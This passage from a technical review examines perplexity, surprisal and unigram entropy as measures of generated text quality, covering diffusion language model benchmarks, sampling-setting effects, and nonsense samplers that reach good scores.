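The sequence of 100 heads is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there are so many sequences with 60 heads that together they have a probability of 8%. About 97% of the time, the number of heads will be between 50 and 70, which puts the average surprisal between 0.63 and 0.71 nats. The long-run average, 0.67 nats, is the entropy of the coin: the surprisal to expect from a sequence that the coin really produced. (This is the entropy of a whole distribution, unlike unigram entropy,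 which describes the variety of tokens within one text.)

Human writing also contains less likely tokens. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran open language models over human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia articles, and recorded each token's rank among the model's predictions. The median rank was 1 or 2, but the mean was between 50 and 155, because writers mostly used one of the most expected tokens and occasionally one from far down the list.

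Garcés Arias and colleagues also checked how often the writer's token fell outside the cut-offs that generators commonly use. The ten most probable tokens held 82% of the models' probability on average, and 18.8% of the human tokens were outside them. A looser cut-off, which held 92% of the probability, excluded 8.8%. Human writers thus chose improbable tokens about as often as the models' probabilities would suggest. They point out that this match is only an average and could hide errors at individual positions. Still, it helps explain why a generator that never samples outside such a cut-off writes more predictable text than people do.

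### The expected-information hypothesis

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, turned this idea into a testable claim. Their expected-information hypothesis is that text which people find human-like has a total surprisal close to the entropy of natural language. If a model *q* approximates the language well, its own entropy can stand in for the language's, so human-like text *y* should satisfy

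$$\left| -\ln q(y) - H(q) \right| \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{where}\qquad H(q) = -\sum_{y} q(y) \ln q(y)$$

for some fairly small *ε*. Nobody can compute this sum over all possible texts, but the average surprisal of random samples from the model gives an estimate of it.

They tested the hypothesis on stories from a version of GPT-2 and news summaries from another model, BART. Each model generated text with several methods, some that searched for probable text and others that sampled at random. Five people rated each text, including the human-written originals, from 0 to 7. For every story prompt or article, they estimated the entropy from 100 random samples and set *ε* to one standard deviation of the samples' surprisal. The human texts and the three best-rated machine texts had surprisal within *ε* of the entropy significantly more often than random samples did. Texts inside this range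 also had higher average ratings than those outside it.

The worst-rated texts had much lower surprisal than the rest, which is good evidence that text can be too predictable. The evidence that text can be too surprising is weak, because most of the writing methods favoured probable text and fewer than 5% of the rated texts were above the range. For that claim, Meister and colleagues rely on the common observation that extremely improbable text tends to be incoherent.

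The 2020 experiment also shows that a surprisal near the entropy doesn't guarantee quality. Plain random samples from a model have a surprisal near its entropy by definition, yet Zhang and colleagues found that raters liked them least. They attribute this to training, which penalises a model heavily for giving good text a low probability but only lightly for giving bad text some probability. The result for the prompt where 99.5% of samples fell short of the turning point also fits the hypothesis poorly, because it suggests that the best-rated text was more predictable than nearly everything the model would write at random.

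### Models trained on human preferences

Both experiments used models from before chatbots. Developers now usually train a model further on human preferences, which can change how probability relates to quality. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) studied a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that had gone through this training. The study measured the probability of its answers under the original model, and their quality with a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer.

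Individual answers with higher probability tended to have higher reward (rank correlation 0.38). The relationship reversed across collections of answers generated with different sampling settings, where average log probability and average reward had a correlation of -0.93. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are compared.

The reversal follows from the way preference training changes a model. Ideally, the new model's probability *q*(*y*) for an answer *y* depends on its probability *p*(*y*) under the original model and its reward *r*(*y*):

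$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln q(y) = \ln p(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \ln Z$$

Here *β* sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour, and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. As with the coin, the average of ln *q*(*y*) over a large sample will almost certainly be close to the negative of the entropy, which is fixed. The averages of ln *p*(*y*) and *r*(*y*)/*β* must therefore add up to roughly a fixed value. If one large sample has a higher average log probability under the original model than another, its average reward must be lower.

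The correlation of -0.93 is less precise than it looks. It comes from 50,000 collections, but these are resamples of the output from only 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. The log probabilities are also totals for whole answers, so longer answers tend to have lower totals, and part of the correlation could come from the reward model giving longer answers higher scores. Still, even if the more predictable of two answers is usually better, a researcher can't conclude that the more predictable of two systems is better.

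### Professional writers and language models

Readers value some unpredictability in fiction, so fiction is a good test of whether less surprising text is better. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, used short stories from the *New Yorker* and from workshops for skilled writers. A model read each story up to a certain sentence, then wrote its own next sentence with the same number of tokens as the author's. The same model then scored both sentences. Across 28 models, the median ratio of the author's average surprisal to the model's ranged from 2.0 to 3.9, and the ratio of perplexities ranged from 2.8 to 8.8. Sui did not use cut-offs during sampling, so they can't explain the gap.

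Much of the gap comes from letting each model score its own writing. A model picks tokens that it considers probable, while the author had no such guide. Sui therefore had a separate judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, score the sentences from four of the models along with the authors' sentences:

| Stories | Authors' perplexity | Models' perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* | 22.5 | 15.4 to 21.3 |
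| Writing workshops | 16.1 | 10.9 to 15.0 |

With the separate judge, the authors' text still had a higher average surprisal than text from any of the four models, but only by 2% to 16%. These figures better reflect how much the texts themselves differ.

Sui also used a reward model trained on experts' preferences about creative writing to test whether more surprising sentences were better. Quality peaked at an intermediate surprisal in 34% of the combinations of model and dataset for human text, and in 31% for the models' text. These peaks were about 2.0 standard deviations above the average surprisal for human text and 1.5 for the models'. If surprisal is normally distributed, about 2% of the human sentences would be more surprising than the peak. In most of the data, then, quality rose slightly with surprisal or showed no clear trend.

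The relationship was weak, with average correlations of 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for the models' text. One likely reason is that the quality score covered a passage of 150 to 400 words, while surprisal was measured only on the last sentence. A reward model is also an imperfect substitute for readers. The results give some evidence that quality peaks at a certain level of surprisal, but they don't locate the peak precisely enough to use it as a target.

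Scientific papers also show a weak trend of this kind. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) scored 8,005 conference papers with several language models and found that papers with higher perplexity had slightly better reviews, with correlations as low as 0.03. Award-winning papers also had higher perplexity. This is probably due more to new ideas than to writing style, but ranking the papers from lowest to highest perplexity would put many of the best ones near the bottom.

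### Similar scores for plain and broken text

In their study of model conditioning, Macocco and colleagues compared the two carrot texts quoted earlier with three other continuations, using a 13-billion-parameter model called OLMo2 as the judge:

| Continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", over and over | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots as a source of vitamin A | 5.15 |
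| A sentence about London's population and financial district | 14.41 |
| The opening of a fairy tale about a rabbit | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

Macocco and colleagues attribute the question's high score to the odd use of "carrot" and the shortness of the sentence. The two lowest scores are more troublesome because they are so close. The broken text's average surprisal is only 0.18 nats below that of the plain sentences about vitamin A, so a cut-off strict enough to reject the broken text could easily reject the plain sentences too.

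The type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words, had a rank correlation of 0.81 with rated fluency, while perplexity had none. The ratio worked here because the most common fault was repetition. It would not flag a text made of random words, and it falls as a text gets longer, so the texts being compared need to be of similar length.

Using a better language model as the judge would not remove every misleadingly low score. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a broad class of Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. If such a model predicts at least one sequence accurately and confidently, another sequence must have very low perplexity even though the model predicts it wrongly.

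### Reporting the distance from human text

The practical rule is to compare a text with a matched baseline of human writing, as when comparing writers, and report how many standard deviations its average surprisal lies above or below the baseline's mean. Ideally, the human texts respond to the same prompts. The judge's entropy is not a suitable target because it describes what the judge would write.

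In *Voice Under Revision*, language models rewrote personal narratives, so each rewrite can be compared with a nearly ideal human text, the original story. GPT-5.4 lowered perplexity by 1.18 standard deviations, Claude Sonnet by 0.44 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.19. GPT-5.4's versions would rank first if lower perplexity were better, but they rank last by how close their perplexity is to that of the originals.

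Paneru (2026), in *Please Make it Sound like Human*, interprets perplexity in both directions in this way. Three models learned to rewrite machine-written passages in a more human style, and GPT-2 scored the results. The last column gives the difference in log perplexity from the human versions, which needs no standard deviation:

| Writer | Perplexity | Difference from human text (nats) |
|---|---|---|
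| People | 23.69 | 0 |
| BART-base | 26.69 | +0.12 |
| BART-large | 27.15 | +0.14 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.03 | -0.96 |

Mistral-7B has by far the lowest perplexity, and its distance from the human value correctly marks it as unusual. Its passages were about 50% longer than the human ones and much less varied in vocabulary. But BART-base comes closest to the human value, even though it was trained for only ten steps on 128 examples, to check that the program worked. Its passages scored 30 on a standard scale of reading ease, compared with 46 for the human versions and 45 for BART-large. A distance near zero is therefore weak evidence of quality, but a large distance in either direction is a good reason to read the texts.

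Averages can also hide problems. Suppose human texts have a mean surprisal of 3.0 nats with a standard deviation of 0.4. If half of a generator's texts score 2.2 because they are repetitive and the other half score 3.8 because they are incoherent, their mean is also 3.0, even though every text is two standard deviations away from it. Reporting the share of texts below the 5th percentile of human scores and above the 95th would reveal this.

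Scoring each text separately cannot reveal that a generator keeps writing the same text, however the scores are summarized. In *SOL*, Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) replaced a growing share of a sample with copies of one text. The average variety of tokens within each text stayed the same, and generative perplexity improved. If the copied text had a typical human score, its measured distance from human text would be close to zero however many copies there were. They propose using the judge's internal activations to compare the whole collection with a collection of human texts.

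The rule also fails when ordinary human writing is the wrong goal. Zhang and colleagues note that people make mistakes that a perfect generator would not imitate, and correcting a spelling mistake usually makes a text less surprising than the human average. Safety instructions and books for beginning readers should be more predictable than most writing. For texts like these, the target should come from good examples of the same kind, such as instructions that readers have followed without trouble.

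## Comparing text generators by the perplexity of their output

Generative perplexity, the usual score for diffusion language models, has the same problems as scoring single texts, and it also falls when a generator's output becomes less varied. Changing the sampling settings can make the output less varied, and so lower the score, without any change to the model.

### Why diffusion models need a separate judge

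Researchers can't calculate the exact perplexity of a diffusion model on held-out human text. MDLM, a masked diffusion language model from 2024, starts from a row of blanks and fills in some of them at each step, and there are too many possible sequences of steps to add up their probabilities. Other diffusion models, such as Plaid and LangFlow, refine continuous vectors and convert them to tokens at the end. Franca and Tong explain that for these models, the probability of a text is an integral over all the vectors that would convert to it, which is also infeasible to calculate.

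For many diffusion models, researchers can calculate an upper bound on the average surprisal of held-out text. *Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this bound equals the true average surprisal plus a gap of unknown size, which can differ between models. If model A has a bound of 2 nats and model B a bound of 3, the true values could be 1 and 2.5, making A better, or 1.9 and 0.5, making B better. The only safe comparison is between a diffusion model's bound and an autoregressive model's exact value. If the bound is lower, the diffusion model predicts the text better, but if it is higher, either model could be better.

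In *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots*, Zekri, Uscidda and colleagues (2026) follow the usual practice of listing exact perplexities alongside upper bounds. Their results table gives an exact perplexity of 20.49 for an autoregressive model and "≤ 31.03" for a masked diffusion model that they trained on the same amount of text. Because the second number is only an upper bound, the two don't show which model predicts better. One of their own models has a bound of 7.65, which would put it ahead of the autoregressive model if the figure includes every term of the bound. Their formula contains a constant that doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it can be left out during training but must be included when calculating a perplexity to report.

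Generative perplexity avoids these difficulties because it needs only samples from the generator and a judge to score them. *Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) explains why the judge is usually GPT-2 Large. Most of this research trains models of about 150 million parameters, a size universities can afford, on OpenWebText, a collection of about 9 billion tokens. OpenWebText is a public imitation of WebText, the private collection on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. Both consist of web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three. GPT-2 Large was therefore trained on text very similar to what the generators are supposed to produce.

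The perplexity of human text varies widely between collections. Franca and Tong scored two collections with GPT-2 Large and got a perplexity of 17.1 for OpenWebText and 56.9 for LM1B, which consists of news sentences in shuffled order. Part of the difference arises because the LM1B texts were shorter, at 128 tokens compared with 1,024.

### Entropy plus divergence

Let *G*(*x*) be the probability that the generator produces the text *x*, and *R*(*x*) the probability that the judge gives it. If every text has *L* tokens, the logarithm of the generative perplexity is the average of -ln *R*(*x*) over the generator's output, divided by *L*. For any text that the generator can produce,

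$$-\ln R(x) = -\ln G(x) + \ln\frac{G(x)}{R(x)}$$

Averaging both sides over the generator's output gives

$$L \ln(\text{generative perplexity}) = H(G) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, R)$$

The first term, *H*(*G*), is the generator's entropy, which measures how varied its output is as a whole. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the generator from the judge, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A generator can lower its perplexity by matching the judge more closely or by producing less varied output, and the score alone doesn't show which has happened.

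Held-out perplexity has the same form, but the roles are different. If *P* is the distribution of human text and *M* is the model under test, then

$$L \ln(\text{held-out perplexity}) = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M)$$

Here the entropy is that of the human text, the constant that cancels out when researchers compare models on the same text.

A judge that knows only three texts, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, shows what this does to a ranking. In the table, each text counts as one token. The last column treats each generator as a predictor and tests it on texts drawn with the judge's probabilities:

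| Generator | Entropy (nats) | Divergence from judge (nats) | Generative perplexity | Held-out perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the judge exactly | 1.03 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Produces all three texts equally often | 1.10 | 0.07 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Produces only the first two, equally often | 0.69 | 0.26 | 2.6 | Infinite |
| Always produces the first text | 0 | 0.69 | 2.0 | Infinite |

The exact copy is the best possible predictor, but it ranks third by generative perplexity. The generator that always produces the first text gets the best score despite having the largest divergence in the table, at 0.69 nats, because its entropy is 1.03 nats lower than the exact copy's. It would fail completely as a predictor because it gives the other two texts zero probability.

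No generator can score better than one that always produces the judge's most probable text, since an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it. Franca and Tong also show that every step towards this extreme improves the score. In the example, a generator that copies the judge half the time and otherwise repeats the first text scores 2.4, compared with 2.8 for always copying the judge and 2.0 for always repeating the first text. Tuning a generator to minimise generative perplexity therefore rewards each loss of variety.

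The generator's entropy is hard to estimate from samples, which makes it hard to correct the comparison by subtracting it. A typical benchmark has about 1,000 samples per generator, and usually no two are the same. The simplest estimate of entropy from 1,024 different texts is ln 1,024, or 6.9 nats, whether the generator could have produced a billion texts or vastly more. Human texts of 1,024 tokens have a perplexity of 17.1, which suggests their entropy could be as high as 2,900 nats. Better estimates need strong assumptions about the structure of the text.

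Even with a perfect estimate, the corrected perplexity would barely penalize a generator for missing texts. Suppose a generator copies the judge but never produces texts that make up half of the judge's probability. Its divergence from the judge is ln 2, or 0.69 nats per text, which would change the corrected perplexity by less than 0.1% over 1,024 tokens. Franca and Tong call this penalty zero, which is slightly too strong but makes no practical difference.

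### The same model at different sampling settings

The generator in these formulas is a trained model together with the program that draws tokens from it. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) measured how much the program matters by changing only two settings in a public version of MDLM and keeping its weights the same.

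The first was the temperature. The program raises each token's probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.9, a token that was 1,000 times as probable as another becomes about 2,150 times as probable, so unlikely tokens come up less often.

The other setting was the precision of the random numbers. To draw a token, the program adds random noise to every token's score and picks the highest total. With 32-bit numbers, the noise can't reach its most extreme values, so the program draws very improbable tokens too rarely. Kaiwen Zheng and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, and 64-bit sampling has since become the default in many programs.

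The table shows the generative perplexity of 128 texts of 1,024 tokens at each combination of settings. The judge was GPT-2, not GPT-2 Large.

| Steps | Temperature 1, 64-bit (standard) | Temperature 1, 32-bit | Temperature 0.9, 64-bit | Temperature 0.9, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 357.6 | 338.7 | 109.8 | 102.2 |
| 64 | 154.9 | 107.6 | 53.1 | 41.3 |
| 256 | 115.5 | 61.5 | 40.9 | 28.1 |
| 1,024 | 107.1 | 42.5 | 36.6 | 21.8 |

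At 1,024 steps, the two settings together lowered perplexity from 107.1 to 21.8. GPT-2 Large gave almost the same figures on a smaller sample, 103.8 and 21.4. Lowering the temperature to 0.85 with 32-bit sampling reduced perplexity to 16.3, about the level of human text.

Precision alone lowered perplexity by 5% at 16 steps and by 60% at 1,024. A likely reason is that MDLM makes a new draw for each blank at each step, and one of the options is to leave it blank. With more steps, a blank is less likely to be filled at any one step, so every token has a lower probability in the draw and more tokens are too improbable to be selected with 32-bit noise.

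The effect probably also explains a disagreement between two recent benchmarks. Both tested the following generators on OpenWebText with 1,024 tokens per text and 1,024 steps. The figures in brackets are unigram entropies, in nats:

| Generator | Franca and Tong | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive baseline | 35.3 (5.58) | 35.36 (5.58) |
| LangFlow | 37.0 (5.25) | 36.16 (5.25) |
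| Duo | 90.8 (5.43) | 77.18 (5.54) |
| SEDD | 110.0 (5.62) | 41.03 (5.26) |
| MDLM | 110.5 (5.64) | 42.25 (5.28) |

The two benchmarks agree closely on the autoregressive baseline and LangFlow, so the two groups must have scored texts in much the same way. But perplexity for MDLM and SEDD is less than half as high in the second benchmark as in the first, which moves them from behind Duo to well ahead of it. MDLM's second score is almost identical to the 42.5 that Amin and colleagues got with 32-bit sampling at temperature 1, where unigram entropy was 5.33. Most likely, the first benchmark used 64-bit sampling for these models and the second used 32-bit.

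Sampling settings can also make a newer model look better than an older one. A version of Duo distilled to produce good text in fewer steps had a best perplexity of 51.2 under GPT-2 Large, at 256 steps. The older MDLM reached 44.5 in 64 steps at temperature 0.9 with 32-bit sampling. This comparison favours MDLM, because Amin and colleagues did not tune the settings for Duo. It shows that the distilled model's lead over MDLM at standard settings could come from the settings, but not which model is better.

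### Why a lower temperature can be a real improvement

A lower temperature reduces variety, but it also partly corrects a fault in masked diffusion models, so the gain in perplexity is not entirely an artefact. When such a model fills several blanks in the same step, it draws each token independently of the others. If two blanks should hold the name of a city, it could combine "New" with "Angeles", even if its probabilities for each blank were perfect.

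Amin and colleagues work through an example with two tokens, each 0 or 1, that should agree 70% of the time. The model's probabilities match this exactly. It generates the tokens over two steps, and each token is equally likely to appear in either step. Half the time, both appear in the same step, so they are drawn independently and agree only 50% of the time. Otherwise, the second draw is conditioned on the first, and they agree 70% of the time. Overall they agree 60% of the time, which is too random. If a lower temperature makes tokens drawn in separate steps agree 90% of the time, the overall rate is exactly 70%.

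The lower temperature makes the model's individual predictions worse, since 90% is further from the truth than 70%. The same happened with real text, where lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 raised the average held-out surprisal by 0.036 to 0.068 nats per token for three versions of MDLM, while generative perplexity fell by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. A prompted judge that read the outputs in groups also rated the texts from the lower setting as better and more varied, so some of the fall in perplexity is probably a real gain, though perplexity alone can't show how much.

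### Unigram entropy as a safeguard

To catch generators that lower their perplexity by repeating themselves, researchers now often report unigram entropy as well. For a single text, it is

$$H_{\text{uni}}(x) = -\sum_{v} f_v \ln f_v$$

where *f<sub>v</sub>* is the share of the text's tokens that are the token *v*. A text of 1,024 identical tokens has a unigram entropy of 0, and one with 1,024 different tokens has 6.93. The reported figure is the average over all the generator's texts.

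Human text provides the target, but published values for it differ. Pynadath and colleagues measured a mean of 5.43 on OpenWebText's validation texts, with the middle half of the texts between 5.37 and 5.55. Zekri and colleagues cite a typical range of 5.60 to 5.70 from earlier work. The choice of target affects which settings look right. For example, MDLM's standard settings at 1,024 steps give 5.63, which is within the range Zekri and colleagues cite but above the middle half of the OpenWebText texts.

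Unigram entropy detects a text that keeps repeating a few words, but it ignores token order. If a generator writes a passage of 512 tokens and then repeats it word for word, every token's count doubles and its share stays the same, so the unigram entropy doesn't change, although the perplexity falls sharply. Like any score computed on one text at a time, unigram entropy also doesn't detect similarity between texts.

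Jiang and colleagues assembled collections of 512 texts from OpenWebText passages to demonstrate these weaknesses, with GPT-2 Large as the judge:

| Collection | Generative perplexity | Average unigram entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human texts | 15.14 | 5.443 |
| One human text, copied 512 times | 6.43 | 5.735 |
| Different texts, each with a passage that starts again halfway through | 4.63 | 5.264 |
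| 205 repetitive texts and 307 made of unrelated fragments | 11.32 | 5.437 |

The copied text was chosen for its low perplexity and above-average unigram entropy, so it looks better than human text on both measures, although the collection has no variety. In the last collection, the repetitive texts have a unigram entropy of 5.118 and the fragmented ones 5.650. Averaging gives almost exactly the human value, which hides both faults.

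### Comparing whole curves

Pynadath and colleagues argue that a single pair of perplexity and entropy scores mostly reflects the chosen settings. They compared MDLM, Duo and their own model, CANDI, at three sets of temperatures between 0.875 and 1, and the ranking by perplexity changed with the set. They report that the unigram entropies were within about 0.3 nats of one another, but the gap was larger in one set, where MDLM had 5.89 and Duo had 5.07 at 8 steps. Even these values don't look like obvious failures.

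Under this decomposition, if a generator's entropy falls by *δ* nats per token and its divergence from the judge stays the same, its perplexity falls by a factor of *e<sup>δ</sup>*. Even a small drop of 0.3 nats per token lowers perplexity by 26%.

They propose running each generator at many temperatures and plotting perplexity against unigram entropy, which gives a curve for each generator. A researcher then compares the curves at the same unigram entropy, for example the 5.43 of human text, or at the same perplexity. The reasoning comes from rearranging the decomposition:

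$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, R) = L \ln(\text{generative perplexity}) - H(G)$$

If two generators have the same entropy, the one with the lower perplexity must be closer to the judge. If one generator's curve of perplexity against entropy is below the other's everywhere, that generator is closer to the judge at every entropy.

Which generator did best depended on where the perplexity-entropy curves were compared, which a single ranking would have hidden. Duo had the lowest perplexity at the entropy of human text. CANDI had the highest entropy at a perplexity of 17.54, the value for an autoregressive model on held-out text.

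Zekri and colleagues plot similar curves, but they vary the number of steps, from 32 to 1,024, and use only 64-bit sampling. Text from one of their masked models had lower perplexity at 64 steps than text from an earlier kind of masked model at 1,024, with about the same unigram entropy. This is better evidence than perplexity alone, but it doesn't show how either model would do at another temperature, so the earlier model's settings may have been poorly chosen.

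### Two or three texts can match both scores

The equation above uses *H*(*G*), the entropy of the generator's whole output, but the curves use unigram entropy. Pynadath and colleagues recognise this and assume that both measures rank generators in the same order. They argue that unigram entropy approximates the entropy at each position in the text, measured across samples and averaged over positions, and that the entropies of all the positions add up to at least *H*(*G*). A generator with a lower unigram entropy would then have a lower upper bound on *H*(*G*).

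Neither step justifies ranking the generators. The generator that always copies one text has a unigram entropy of 5.735, but its entropy at each position is zero, because the same token appears there every time. Upper limits on two generators' entropies also don't show which entropy is higher. If one is at most 10 and the other is at most 8, the true values could be 2 and 7.

In the MDLM results, unigram entropy at 1,024 steps fell from 5.63 with the standard settings to 5.01 with the lowest-perplexity settings in the table. If the true entropy per token had fallen by the same 0.62 nats, with no change in the output's divergence from the judge, perplexity would have dropped from 107.1 to 57.6. It dropped to 21.8. Either the output moved much closer to the judge's distribution, or its true entropy fell by far more than its unigram entropy. Perplexity and unigram entropy are compatible with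 both explanations.

Two proofs show that the problem is general. Each possible text can be plotted as a point, with its average surprisal on one axis and its unigram entropy on the other. If all texts have the same length, a generator's scores are a weighted average of these points, so they lie inside the polygon that encloses the points. Any point inside a polygon also lies inside a triangle formed by three of its corners. Jiang and colleagues use this kind of argument to prove that, for any generator, another one that produces at most three texts has exactly the same perplexity and unigram entropy.

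Three invented texts can match human writing in this way:

| Text | Average surprisal (nats) | Unigram entropy (nats) | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 5.2 | 40% |
| B | 3.5 | 5.6 | 40% |
| C | 3.2 | 5.8 | 20% |
| Average | 2.84 | 5.48 | |

An average surprisal of 2.84 nats is a perplexity of 17.1. Franca and Tong report exactly these values, 17.1 and 5.48, for human text from OpenWebText. The three-text generator has an entropy of about 1.1 nats for a whole text. Collecting more samples would make its two scores more precise but would not move them further from the human values.

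Amin and colleagues prove a related result about the best possible trade-offs, where no generator could improve one score without worsening the other. These lie on the polygon's edge, and any point on an edge is a mixture of the two texts at its ends, so two texts are enough to reach the best perplexity at any given unigram entropy. This result is a more direct objection to the curves, because a generator that alternates between two fluent, varied documents could beat every genuine generator at matched entropy. The proof applies to any pair of scores computed on one text at a time, so using a better judge wouldn't fix the problem.

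The proofs show what the scores can't rule out, not that trained generators behave this way. But one of the models in Franca and Tong's benchmark comes uncomfortably close. Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences a generator's texts share with one another:

| Source | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 |
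| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.545 |

CoBit-M's texts overlap about ten times as much as Plaid's or people's, yet it beats Plaid on both of the usual scores, with lower perplexity and higher unigram entropy. Under the assumption behind the curves, CoBit-M would therefore be closer to the judge than Plaid is. Running CoBit-M for more steps lowered its perplexity and increased the overlap. Franca and Tong also built untrained generators that write nonsense and still score well on both perplexity and unigram entropy.

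### What the curves control for

The curves remain useful for separating a change of settings from a change of model. The full results of Amin and colleagues make it possible to check this for numerical precision. The table pairs settings with similar unigram entropy (in brackets) for a version of MDLM that they trained themselves, at 1,024 steps:

| 64-bit sampling | 32-bit sampling |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1.00: 108.2 (5.63) | Temperature 1.10: 96.0 (5.60) |
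| Temperature 0.95: 62.9 (5.46) | Temperature 1.05: 61.5 (5.46) |
| Temperature 0.85: 25.5 (5.07) | Temperature 0.90: 22.5 (5.03) |
| Temperature 0.80: 18.1 (4.84) | Temperature 0.85: 16.7 (4.82) |

At matched entropy, the two precisions have nearly the same perplexity, although at temperature 1 their perplexities are 108.2 and 41.9. Changing the precision mostly moves the model along a single curve of perplexity against entropy, so a researcher who compared curves would not mistake the lower perplexity for a sign of a better model.

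Longer training moves the curve. A version of the same model trained for 20,800 steps had a perplexity of 96.0 at a unigram entropy of 5.43, while the version in the table, trained for 915,000 steps, had a perplexity of 62.9 at an entropy of 5.46. But Pynadath and colleagues found that the curves for MDLM, Duo and CANDI hardly changed between 50,000 and a million training steps. Most of the improvement may come before 50,000 steps. They also suggest that generative perplexity may be too crude to detect later gains.

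Matching on unigram entropy also controls for some generators using a narrower range of words within each text, but not for repeated passages or similarity between texts. Comparing one model at different temperatures is therefore safer than comparing different kinds of model, which may lose variety in different ways.

At least one other measure has to compare the texts with one another. The simplest is the share of exact duplicates, but it misses texts that differ only slightly. Jiang and colleagues made 512 different texts from one article by substituting names and numbers, leaving 986 of the 1,024 token positions identical. Franca and Tong recommend position-wise entropy, which is the entropy of the tokens at each position across samples, averaged over all positions. It would show how similar these texts are, since it can't exceed 0.23 nats when only 38 positions vary across 512 samples.

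Position-wise entropy works better as a separate warning than as a correction to generative perplexity. Franca and Tong tried dividing generative perplexity by the exponential of this entropy, which removes the reward for producing the same text every time. But the corrected score also falls when the tokens within a text depend more strongly on one another, whether because of grammar or because the second half of each text copies the first.

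## Checking the measure with generators that write nonsense

Any measure of text quality should give a worse score to text that is incoherent by construction than to human writing or the output of trained models. Such text makes an easy test because nobody has to rate it to know that it is bad.

*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) tested generative perplexity with a generator that writes nonsense. The generator picked the first 15% of each text's tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, then chose each later token to bring the running perplexity as close as possible to that of human text. The perplexity of the resulting text differed from that of human text by 0.05, while that of GPT-2's best-rated output differed by 1.54. Scoring text by how close its perplexity is to that of human text, instead of by how low it is, therefore doesn't protect against a generator built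 to match human perplexity.

### Four samplers that need no training

That generator had to consult a language model for most of its tokens. Franca and Tong managed without one. They built four samplers from counts of the tokens and phrases in a training collection:

| Sampler | How it writes a text |
|---|---|
| Top-*k* | Draws every token independently from the *k* most common tokens, in proportion to their frequency |
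| Mirror-*k* | Draws the first half in the same way, then copies it to make the second half |
| Periodic-*k* | Lists the *k* most common tokens in order of frequency, and repeats the list until the text is full |
| Phrase bank-*m* | Joins five-token phrases drawn at random from the *m* most common ones |

A Periodic-400 text opens with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to", "of" and "and", continues through 394 more tokens, and starts again. The sampler produces this same text every time. The table shows how the samplers scored with GPT-2 Large as the judge:

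| Source | OpenWebText: perplexity | OpenWebText: unigram entropy | LM1B: perplexity | LM1B: unigram entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 56.9 | 4.33 |
| Trained models | 19.3 to 110.5 | 5.18 to 5.64 | 72.1 to 319.9 | 4.13 to 4.39 |
| Periodic (*k* = 400; 64 on LM1B) | 19.6 | 5.93 | 29.4 | 4.16 |
| Mirror (*k* = 5,000) | 40.8 | 5.20 | 62.0 | 3.84 |
| Phrase bank (*m* = 5,000; 1,000 on LM1B) | 60.7 | 4.63 | 79.4 | 4.04 |
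| Top-*k* (*k* = 64; 32 on LM1B) | 99.9 | 3.78 | 75.0 | 2.99 |

On OpenWebText, only one of the 12 trained models had a lower perplexity than Periodic-400. On LM1B, Periodic and Mirror both had lower perplexity than every trained model, and Periodic's was also lower than that of human text. Top-*k* and the phrase bank can be identified by their low unigram entropy, but Periodic-400 has the highest unigram entropy in the OpenWebText benchmark.

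A researcher who compared the scores with those of human text would notice that an entropy of 5.93 is too high. Shortening the list lowers the entropy, but it also lowers the perplexity. Periodic samplers with entropies between 5.18 and 5.64 had perplexities of 4.73 to 7.14, far below that of human text. Comparing both scores with human values would expose these samplers, but a researcher who treated lower perplexity and higher entropy as better would rate them highly. Even comparing both scores with human values can fail, because a mixture of a few texts can match both.

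### Why a repeated list is predictable

A perplexity of 19.6 over 1,024 tokens corresponds to a total surprisal of about 3,050 nats. If all of it came from the first 400 tokens, they would average 7.6 nats each, a perplexity of about 2,000. The list can therefore be almost unpredictable to the judge the first time, as long as the repeats add almost no surprisal. Likewise, Mirror has a perplexity of 40.8, and if its copied half added no surprisal, the first half would have a perplexity of 40.8 squared, or about 1,660.

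*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) explains how a language model can predict the repeats. Attention heads are the parts of a Transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. One head records, at each token, which token came before it. A head in a later layer, called the induction head, uses these records to find the token that followed the current one last time, and raises the probability that it will follow again. When "of" reappears in the Periodic text, the induction head raises the probability of "and", which followed it before. Each token in the list has only one successor, so the lookup is never ambiguous.

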